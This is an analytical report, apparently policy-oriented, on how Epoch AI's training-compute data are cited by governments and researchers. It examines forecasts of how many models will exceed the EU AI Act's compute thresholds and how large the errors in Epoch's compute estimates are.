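The US Federal Reserve has used at least two of Epoch's datasets in staff notes. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) compares countries on separate measures because composite indices depend on how their components are weighted. One measure is AI supercomputer capacity, based partly on Epoch's data. The blog Awesome Capital (2025), which appears to have reprinted the note, includes a caveat under the chart that the machines in the data make up an estimated 10–20% of the world total.

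The official chart included the warning about coverage, whereas the 2026 Safety Report omitted the error range. Even with the warning, the comparison between countries is unreliable. If the data included 20% of one country's capacity and 10% of another's, the ratio between them would be wrong by a factor of two. Small countries are especially hard to compare, because one missing machine could be a large part of their total. Haag was writing mainly about advanced economies other than the United States, many of which have few such machines.

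In July 2026, another note from the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's chip data to show how far the cost of computing speed and memory bandwidth had fallen, as part of an argument about the cost of running AI models. The note states that chips are only one input. It makes modest use of Epoch's hardware dataset but depends on the rough prices recorded there.

Even a simple count can be reported misleadingly. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese banking group, reported that the number of new American AI models had grown nearly sevenfold since 2018, "to close to 2,000 in 2025". The chart's title shows that this is a cumulative total, but a hurried reader would conclude that American developers had released nearly 2,000 models in one year.

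Most of the evidence that other organisations cite Epoch AI comes from Epoch itself. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports, twice as many as the year before. It listed the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025, among a few highlights, but didn't say which figures the agency had used or what for. The doubling is hard to interpret, since interest in AI was growing quickly and Epoch decided which mentions were notable.

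The same document includes comments from ten people who use Epoch's work. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, named Epoch among the organisations he cites most often. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, said it was probably the one he cited most. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security said Epoch's work on reasoning models had helped him describe trends accurately in his policy analysis. These accounts are credible, as the people giving them have no obvious reason to exaggerate, but Epoch asked for them in a survey and chose which to print, so anyone who had found the data useless or misleading would be unlikely to appear.

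Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German think tank, made the comment that comes closest to linking Epoch's data to a government decision. He said that KIRA had "relied heavily" on Epoch's GPU clusters database to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world's in a report on the country's AI compute strategy, and that the report had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. The comparison has the same weakness as Haag's, because the database is missing so much of the world's capacity.

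### Why repeated citations are not confirmation

Similar figures from the Safety Report, a central bank and several think tanks would be evidence of accuracy only if each had made its own estimate. Averaging four equally good estimates with unrelated errors halves the typical error. Four reports that copy one estimate all have the same error as the original, and if Epoch corrects it, all four are out of date.

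Readers can't always tell when two sources rely on the same Epoch data. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 that they attribute to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, compute keeps growing until 2030 in line with "current estimates", and both references are to Epoch. On this point, the OECD scenario isn't independent support for the Report's own projection, because both rely on Epoch. MUFG credits its chart of AI models to both Epoch and the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. These sources may also overlap, because the AI Index has commissioned data from Epoch, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told Epoch AI that colleagues there use its work extensively.

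Four of the ten people whose comments Epoch printed also worked on the 2026 Safety Report: Fox as a core writer, Bommasani in the writing group, and Anderljung and the forecaster Eli Lifland as informal reviewers. This overlap isn't improper, since the field is small and many potential authors use Epoch's data. But it means that the Report's reliance on Epoch and the think tanks' praise for it partly reflect the views of the same people.

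Repeated citation is some evidence that Epoch's figures are roughly right. Many of the people who cite them know the subject well and would probably notice a figure that was wrong by a factor of a hundred. They are much less likely to notice an error of a factor of two or three for a model whose developer has disclosed nothing, and an error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold.

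### Cited, consulted or decisive

Researchers who study how governments use evidence commonly distinguish three kinds of use. In instrumental use, evidence changes a particular decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps years before they decide anything. In symbolic use, officials cite it to support a decision they would have made anyway.

Most of the use described here is conceptual. The Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it could hardly have been aimed at a particular decision. A minister who learns from it that the largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year may conclude that a fixed compute threshold will soon cover too many models, but no citation would show that influence. The Federal Reserve notes describe the state of an industry. Epoch AI also briefed members of Congress at a conference in 2025, along with congressional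 staff and the British government's AI directorate, and it consulted for the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Officials therefore sought its views directly as well as reading them. Private advice could have affected a decision, but a list of meetings doesn't show that it did.

Symbolic use is harder to rule out, because a citation looks the same whether the author read the data before or after reaching a conclusion. Epoch's reputation makes it attractive for this purpose. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that "all camps" trusted it, at least in federal policy circles. If so, quoting Epoch helps a legislator argue for either a higher or a lower threshold.

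The best testimony that people use Epoch's work to make decisions comes from outside government. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, said that its grantmaking strategy for AI depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that it often estimates this using values from Epoch's reports. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the company was using a method it had developed with Epoch for comparing models across benchmarks, and that the results supported many internal decisions. That method has little to do with training compute. Neither man named a grant or decision that would have gone differently without Epoch's work.

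Evidence of instrumental use by a government would be a document showing that a proposal changed after officials received Epoch's figures, or an official's statement that it had. The German case might provide such evidence. KIRA compared national computing capacity, and senior policymakers discussed the result. Fox mentioned only these conversations, but a later government plan could show whether the policymakers adopted any of KIRA's recommendations.

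## Forecasts: how many models a threshold would cover

A regulator that sets a compute threshold has to plan for the number of models above it, because someone has to test those models and read their developers' reports. Two groups published forecasts of that number in spring 2025, both extrapolating from Epoch's data on notable models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) covers the period to the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) goes to 2030. Both include figures for the end of 2026, so it is time to compare them with the publicly known models.

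### Epoch's projection

Epoch starts with the largest training run of each year:

compute of the largest run = (investment ÷ cost per chip) × working speed per chip × length of the run

Investment here means the purchase price of the whole cluster, which Epoch put at about $3 billion at the start of 2025. Epoch assumed that an H100, with its share of the server and network, cost $24,000 to $48,000 and performed about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It also assumed that the largest run lasted 100 days. At $36,000 per chip, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips, which would perform 3.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. This is close to Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025 and was the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26.

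Epoch then projects each part of the formula forward. Investment has historically roughly tripled each year, and Epoch expects computing power per dollar to grow 1.3-fold a year and training runs to lengthen by 13% a year. Together, these rates would multiply the compute used in the largest run by about 4.4 a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6.

The median scenario doesn't quite follow that trend, although Epoch describes it as a simple extrapolation. Threefold annual growth from $3 billion would reach about $730 billion by the start of 2030, but the scenario has a $200 billion cluster. Epoch lowered that figure from about $300 billion after calculating that the projected training runs would together need too much electricity.

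Epoch next estimates how much compute the other models use. It takes the notable models of 2010 to 2024, measures how far each one was from the growth trend, and rescales the results so that the largest run equals 1. A few models are near the top of this distribution, and many are far below the top. Epoch adjusts the top to match the number of models it expects to have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws as many models at random from the distribution as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above the threshold. For example, if the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, any model with more than 1% of that compute exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

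The three scenarios differ in investment, the number of models near the largest run and the number of notable models released each year.

| Scenario | Largest cluster, 2030 | Models near the largest run, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Total above 10^26 by early 2027 | Total above 10^26 by early 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
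| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch gave the scenarios no probabilities, so the range from 61 to 528 is not a confidence interval. The top of the range deserves little weight, because it comes from an aggressive scenario that Epoch considers unlikely. In that scenario, training alone would need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, when Epoch expected all AI worldwide to have around 100.

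In the first few years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends mainly on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030 a training run of that size would be average, so the total number of models and the spread of their sizes matter more. Using the spread from a single unusual year, such as 2010 or 2017, can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less, so the question about the $200 billion cluster has a limited effect on the results.

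Epoch also tested the method on past data. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. Epoch extended the trend in training compute directly in these tests, so they don't check the assumptions about investment, chips and run length.

Epoch thanked an official at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout the project, so at least one government took an interest in the forecast before it was finished. The acknowledgement doesn't show what the department did with the result.

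### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available to the AI industry. They assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The growth rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and 6.3, from Epoch's data. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective.

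Kumar and Manning then divide each year's training budget among models of different sizes. If *m* is a model's compute as a fraction of the largest run's, the share of the budget that goes to models of that size or smaller is about *m*^k, where *k* is between 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models with up to a tenth of the largest run's compute get 10% of the budget. A program draws models at random from each size band until it has used up the band's budget. Kumar and Manning ran the program 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

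One of those inputs is the largest run's share of the year's training budget. In the worked example, the top band has room for about 56 typical models if the largest run takes 5% of the budget, but only about five if it takes 50%. Apart from one outlier, the share had ranged from about 10% to 46% in recent years, so past data did little to narrow the estimate.

The table gives their medians, with 90% ranges in brackets, beside Epoch's median scenario. All the figures are running totals.

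| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 |

The forecasts are close for 2026, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they aren't independent. Both use the same dataset, Epoch staff commented on Kumar and Manning's draft, and Dean, whose forecast Kumar and Manning relied on, commented on Epoch's. The gap widens in 2027. Epoch assumes that developers release more notable models every year and that a growing share of them exceed 10^26, while Kumar and Manning assume that the industry has to pay for every model out of a limited budget.

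Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the model counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90% ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data that included those years and some of the ranges were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

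A fixed threshold covers more models every year in both forecasts. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest run to date. A regulator could look up the largest model at the start of each quarter and, for the next three months, apply its rules to any new model with at least a tenth as much compute. They estimate that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges as low as 6 and as high as 35. A higher cut-off, at about a third of the largest run, would cover six to eight a year.

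The figure of 14 to 16 models is within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted a regulator to concentrate on when they advised raising the European threshold. But it stays steady from year to year largely because of Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They measure every model relative to the largest run, so the size of the budget cancels out. If the largest run takes 16% of the budget, roughly the middle of their range, and a typical model in the top band has 32% of the largest run's compute, then that band contains 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.32), or about 18 models. The result is the same whether the industry's budget is 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP. It would change only if the largest run's share changed, and they draw that share from the same range every year.

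Past counts give some support to the idea that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest will stay level. There were 7 such models in 2020, then 19, 16 and 11, while training compute grew enormously. Epoch was less confident that the number would stay level, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models.

A moving threshold also needs a reliable figure for the largest run. When Grok-3 was the largest run, a threshold set at a tenth of its estimated compute would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on Epoch's mid-2025 list had estimates at or above that level, and another eight had no estimate. If Grok-3 had used half the compute Epoch estimated, the threshold would have fallen to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and covered seven more models.

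### What counts as one model

In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Only 156 of these were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The projection extrapolates from models like those 84, so Epoch warned that its counts could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds far below the compute used in the largest training runs.

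The missing models hardly affect the count for a threshold near the frontier, where almost every model is notable because of its cost or performance. They matter more for the European threshold of 10^25. If growth continues, that threshold will be about as far below the largest runs at the end of 2028 as 10^23 was in 2025. Kumar and Manning tried to allow for the missing models by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. Their most extreme adjustment raised the median forecast of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359.

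Undisclosed compute can change a count almost as much. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably exceed it, so a reader could justify a count of 127, or 221 if the probable cases are included.

The count also depends on how post-trained versions are treated. Epoch counts versions that share an original training run as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count once. Epoch understood the EU's guidelines to treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Under that rule, a version whose post-training used that much compute would count as a second model, while Epoch would still count one.

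Epoch may not have followed its own rule in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. The list counts GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 separately, and Epoch thought the reasoning models were probably built on something at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 from GPT-4o itself, all three would count as one model under the rule. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

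Even a perfect count would differ from the number of models the law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, and four of the 33 models on Epoch's list have Chinese developers. On the other hand, companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, which neither forecast includes. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether the law would cover video generators such as Sora, but the Commission's July 2025 guidelines include text-to-video models.

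### The forecasts against the known models

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the European threshold matched Epoch AI's early count well. Their medians were 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, or about 34 in mid-2025 by interpolation. Epoch found 33 around then. It also named 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out, so the true number could have been as high as 55. The match covers only a few months, and Kumar and Manning had set the largest model of 2024 to agree with Epoch's data.

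Nobody can make the same comparison for the end of 2026 with much confidence, because Epoch's page still showed the mid-2025 list in November. The published count of 33 is well below Kumar and Manning's forecast of 51 to 119, but it leaves out nearly every model released since they made the forecast.

The gap is much larger above 10^26, where the forecasts for the end of 2026 were 24 and about 30 models. Epoch's list has two models with estimates at that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, released later, is a third. GPT-4.5 may be a fourth, since the evidence about OpenAI's hardware suggests more compute than the model's test scores do.

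Most of this gap probably comes from missing data, because the list is old and developers don't disclose their compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. By then Anthropic had developed Mythos and OpenAI had a new flagship called Sol. Both models could be below 10^26, but that would be surprising, because each developer would have had to use less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 4.

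There is also enough hardware for far more runs of this size. A developer would need about 15,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Chipmakers had delivered the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s by January 2026. Colossus 2, the largest site, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 13 days at its November size. Kumar and Manning expected two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but none is publicly known. A shortage of chips can't explain that, though developers may have preferred to use their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers.

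Some evidence suggests that developers did make such choices and that the forecasts were too high. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5's disappointing reception strengthened doubts about ever larger pre-training runs, though it argues that the race to scale up isn't over. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas even Epoch's conservative scenario projected an increase. Part of that fall may disappear as Epoch adds more models from 2025, since a paper can take years to collect enough citations for its model to qualify. The Stanford report also found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold technical details, which would make both the fall and the gap above 10^26 look larger than they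 are.

Stanford HAI also estimated that AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, less than the 4.1-fold that Kumar and Manning assumed. When they gave nearly all the weight to the lower of their two growth rates, their median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 fell from 24 to 18. A moderate error in the forecast is therefore quite plausible, but the error would have to be much larger for the true number to be three or four.

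### How many people would check them

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

Other reports give slightly different numbers. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Two months later, the New York Times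 still put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The 38 people may have joined other units, or they may be the existing safety unit described as a new team.

With 36 people, the workload depends heavily on which count is right:

| Count of models | Number | Models per person |
|---|---|---|
| Published list above 10^25, mid-2025 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Forecast above 10^25, end of 2026 | 77 | 2.1 |
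| Forecast above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 | 4.6 |
| Forecast above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 | 0.7 |
| New models a year within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 | 0.4 |

These ratios overstate the work in some ways. The totals include old models that hardly anyone uses, and Kumar and Manning's medians imply only about 32 new models above 10^25 during 2026. Many models also share a developer. Twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of those models. A regulator that has reviewed a company's safety procedures doesn't have to start again with each release. Epoch recognised that the number of developers mattered and suggested forecasting it in future.

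Testing a frontier model thoroughly is still a lot of work for two or three people, and some in Brussels wanted a much larger staff from the start. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the forecast caseload of 77 models by about two-thirds without any new hires, but the forecast number above the higher threshold would double to 47 by the end of 2027.

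The staff also have to find out which models are above the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 from three policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their use of compute. The signatories were concerned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

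## Tests against known values: how far off the estimates are

A regulator that can't verify developers' declarations has to rely on outside estimates, so the size of the errors in those estimates matters. Measuring an error requires the true value, which few developers of very large models publish.

Analysts usually check Epoch's two direct methods by comparing their results. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work by Sevilla and others in which the results differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. This is reassuring, but the comparison is possible only when a developer has disclosed a good deal of information. A proper test is more important for the indirect method, which infers compute from benchmark scores, and Epoch has run one.

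### Benchmark imputation on models with known compute

Epoch AI tested its estimates with leave-one-out cross-validation. For each model with known compute, it fitted curves of score against compute to the other models, then used the curves to estimate that model's compute. It also removed the whole Llama 3 family at once, which is a harder test because the curves are then fitted without any models closely related to the ones being estimated.

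| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family removed) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family removed) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
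| Llama 3.1 405B (family removed) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

(Epoch lists the last three only by their compute, which matches those sizes.)

The average error, across overestimates and underestimates, was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The range seems to describe single errors rather than the uncertainty of the average, since all seven results fall inside it. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which scored as well as a typical model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. Five of the seven estimates were too high. Seven estimates are too few to establish a bias, but this pattern would be expected if some of the models were unusually efficient.

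An average error of 2.2 is large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. The test placed three models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but two of them, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were below it. No model was wrongly placed below the threshold, but only Llama 3.1 405B could have been, since it was the only one tested that was above it.

The errors are probably larger in practice. The test could use only models whose developers had disclosed their compute. These were Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all release their models for download. Epoch uses the method mostly for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which disclose much less. If those companies' models are more efficient than the tested ones, the imputed figures will all be too high, and a test that includes none of their models can't detect this.

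The test also included no model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's hardware evidence suggests that the imputed figure for that model is too low, whereas most of the errors in the test were overestimates. Epoch didn't test any reasoning models either, so the error of 2.2 is no guide to the accuracy of estimates for o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the many later leading models that work the same way.

### The list of models above 10^25

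This uncertainty carries over into published counts. Of the 33 models on its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI labelled 9 high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. The 33 don't include another 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out.

To find candidates, staff went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware for very large runs. They then searched leaderboards for any language model that did at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese leaderboards they used a lower bar, the scores of models just under the threshold. This kind of search is good at finding capable models, but it could miss a large model that performed badly, unless its developer was already on the list of companies to check. It also can't find a model its developer has kept secret.

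Seven of the 33 entries were estimated only from benchmark scores. If each of those estimates were 2.2 times too high, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop below the threshold and GPT-4 Turbo would be exactly on it. If each were 4.6 times too high, as the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was, GPT-4.5 would be the only one of the seven still above it. Neither case is very likely, because all the errors would have to be in the same direction, but these companies' methods could cause that.

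The estimates for video models rest on even less evidence. Meta had reported slightly under 10^25 FLOP of training compute for its Movie Gen, and viewers preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2. Epoch inferred from this, and from the two companies' hardware, that Sora and Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The hardware is the stronger evidence, because people might prefer one video generator to another for many reasons besides compute.

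When a model's range overlaps the 10^25 threshold, Epoch sorts it by its estimate, so a model just above the threshold goes into the group of 33 and one just below goes into the group of 22. The 33 are therefore best read as the models that Epoch thinks are more likely than not to be above the threshold.

### The chance that a model is over the line

Epoch's confidence grades make it possible to quantify "more likely than not". For example, Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the error is log-normal, the possible true values form a bell curve centred on that estimate when plotted on a scale of powers of ten.

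Epoch AI describes its 90% ranges as about half a power of ten either way for Confident, one for Likely and one and a half for Speculative. A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviations (σ) are 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 powers of ten. Then:

chance of exceeding the threshold = Φ(log₁₀(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The estimate is 0.32 powers of ten above 10^25. That is 1.06 standard deviations if the grade is Confident, 0.53 if it is Likely and 0.35 if it is Speculative, which gives chances of 86%, 70% and 64%. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

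| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 16% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| **2.1 × 10^25** | **86%** | **70%** | **64%** |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 97% | 83% | 74% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Over 99% | 97% | 90% |

Ordinary improvements in evidence barely help when an estimate is close to the threshold. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and even if that estimate were graded Confident, judging whether the model is over the threshold would be not much better than a coin toss. Epoch was right to name the 22 models it couldn't rule out, because a model with a Speculative estimate at half the threshold still has more than a one-in-three chance of being over it, as the first row shows.

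A regulator would probably want to be more than 64% sure before opening a case. To be 95% sure, it would need an estimate that exceeds the threshold by the full error factor for the entry's confidence grade. That means an estimate of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP for a Confident entry, 10^26 for a Likely one and 3 × 10^26 for a Speculative one. Grok-3 is the only model on the mid-2025 list with an estimate above 3 × 10^26.

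These percentages depend on the grades being right, which is hard to check. Epoch's documentation describes how staff assign a grade but reports no test of whether nine in ten true values fall within the ranges. The percentages also assume a log-normal curve centred on the estimate. Because developers train many more small models than large ones, the true value is somewhat more likely to be below an uncertain estimate than above it. Accounting for this would lower all the percentages a little.

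Specific evidence about a model can matter more than the grade. For GPT-4, 64% is the right level of confidence for someone who knows only the estimate and its "Speculative" label, but someone who trusts the press reports about OpenAI's chips and training time should be much more confident.

Epoch's estimates may also leave out some computation that counts under the law, a source of error that no grade covers. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models tell developers to include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

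The compute used to generate synthetic data could easily determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of its own synthetic text. By the usual formula, the training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. But if a model with 400 billion active parameters generated the text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that took another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total of 1.4 × 10^25 is over the threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth of the text it generated, the total is 8.6 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the new model's size and number of training tokens exactly could still wrongly conclude that it was under the threshold.

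The Commission excludes other work, including failed experiments, safety testing and the original training of the teacher model used in distillation. Its definition is close to Epoch's on these points.

### Errors in a trend

Errors that make a single model impossible to classify may hardly affect a growth rate, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. Suppose developers release 100 models at even intervals over ten years, and each estimate has an independent error of the size that the Likely grade allows, so individual estimates could be off by a factor of ten. The standard error of the fitted slope is σ ÷ (√n × the standard deviation of the release dates), or 0.61 ÷ (10 × 2.9), which is about 0.02 powers of ten a year. Measured growth of fivefold a year would then have a 90% range of roughly 4.6 to 5.4 from estimation error alone, or about 8% either way.

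Epoch's founders allowed for this kind of error from the start, multiplying each estimate in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) by a random number between a half and two before fitting their trends. The paper also described the data as biased "in a number of important ways" and likely to contain mistakes. Random adjustments don't correct bias, though. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, adding more of them won't average the error out, either in a trend or for a single model.

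The effect of a shared bias on a trend depends on whether the bias changes over time. If every estimate is twice the true value, the measured growth rate is correct but the trend line is too high. At fivefold growth a year, it crosses any threshold about five months too early. If only the recent estimates are too high, as they may be now that developers disclose less, the measured growth rate is too high.

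Utilisation could bias estimates in the other direction. In the 22 models with figures for it, Epoch AI found that utilisation had grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year (90% range 1.0 to 1.2). An analyst who assumed a constant 40% would understate growth in compute by a factor of 1.6 over five years. Epoch left utilisation out of its breakdown of what drives compute growth because the sample was small and the effect slight.

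The choice of models can affect a trend more than errors in the individual estimates. In 2018, OpenAI calculated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a web summary of the 2022 paper, used about ten times as much data and gives a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth a year. Both groups estimated the compute of individual models in much the same way. The difference came mostly from which models and years they included, and Epoch concluded that many analyses relying on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace by about a factor of two.

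### Changed definitions and revised entries

Epoch has also changed how it selects models. Its data page gave the citation threshold for a notable model as 1,000 in September 2025, but by June 2026 *Inclusion*, the documentation of its criteria, gave it as 5,000. For the 2022 paper, the researchers used their own judgement to select models from 2020 onwards, because these had had little time to collect citations.

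A higher citation threshold mostly removes academic models, which tend to qualify on citations, while commercial models can still qualify on cost or users. Academic models are usually small and make up a larger share of the early data, so removing them would raise the starting point of a trend and make growth look slower. The effect may be small, since many academic models also qualify by setting a benchmark record.

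Epoch's definition of a frontier model has also changed, probably from the ten largest models at release to the five largest. Its data page used "top 10" in September 2025 and still did when the database contained about 3,500 models. The version of the page for over 3,700 models uses "top 5", as does the current guide to the database's fields. This order suggests that five is the newer rule, although the documentation's overview still used ten in June 2026. A trend line through the top five would be higher than one through the top ten because the models are larger, and the growth rate could also differ.

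Epoch AI's changelog isn't much help in dating these changes. Its entries up to July 2025 include a May 2025 clarification of the frontier criterion, but give no details, and none of them covers the citation threshold.

According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add models almost daily and often fill in the details later, so a model may have no compute estimate until someone has time to calculate one. This delay and the slow build-up of citations make the most recent year in the database look emptier than it will eventually be, so an apparent slowdown in the last few months of a chart may only reflect a backlog.

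The changelog covers changes to the documentation, not to individual figures. An entry's notes explain the current estimate, but a reader who finds a different number in an older report may not be able to tell when or why it changed. Anyone who uses the data for a legal or policy decision should keep a dated copy of the file.

### Missing values

Epoch AI gives training compute for only 38% of the models in its database, and an outside audit suggests that the gaps aren't random. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems, taking compute figures mainly from Epoch and from a processed version of Epoch's series. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample, but for none of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download.

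Costa argues that treating these gaps as random would mean assuming that companies' disclosure habits are unrelated to how much compute they use. A trend fitted only to models with known compute would increasingly reflect the companies that publish, which no longer have the largest training runs.

The contrast is probably sharper in Costa's sample than among models generally. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed to study compute and capability, which favours downloadable models with known compute. The audit also checks only whether figures exist, not whether they are correct. Still, selection alone can't easily explain why there are no figures for any closed model from 2026.

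The gaps also weaken the case for using compute as a stand-in for capability. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a result from METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Legislators have very little recent public data for checking whether a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP still picks out the most capable models.

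### Rival estimates

Two research groups have tried to learn about closed models without relying on Epoch's benchmark curves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. The idea is that better training can improve a model's reasoning without making it larger, but storing more facts takes more parameters. The researchers fitted a straight line to recall accuracy against the logarithm of model size for 93 downloadable models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

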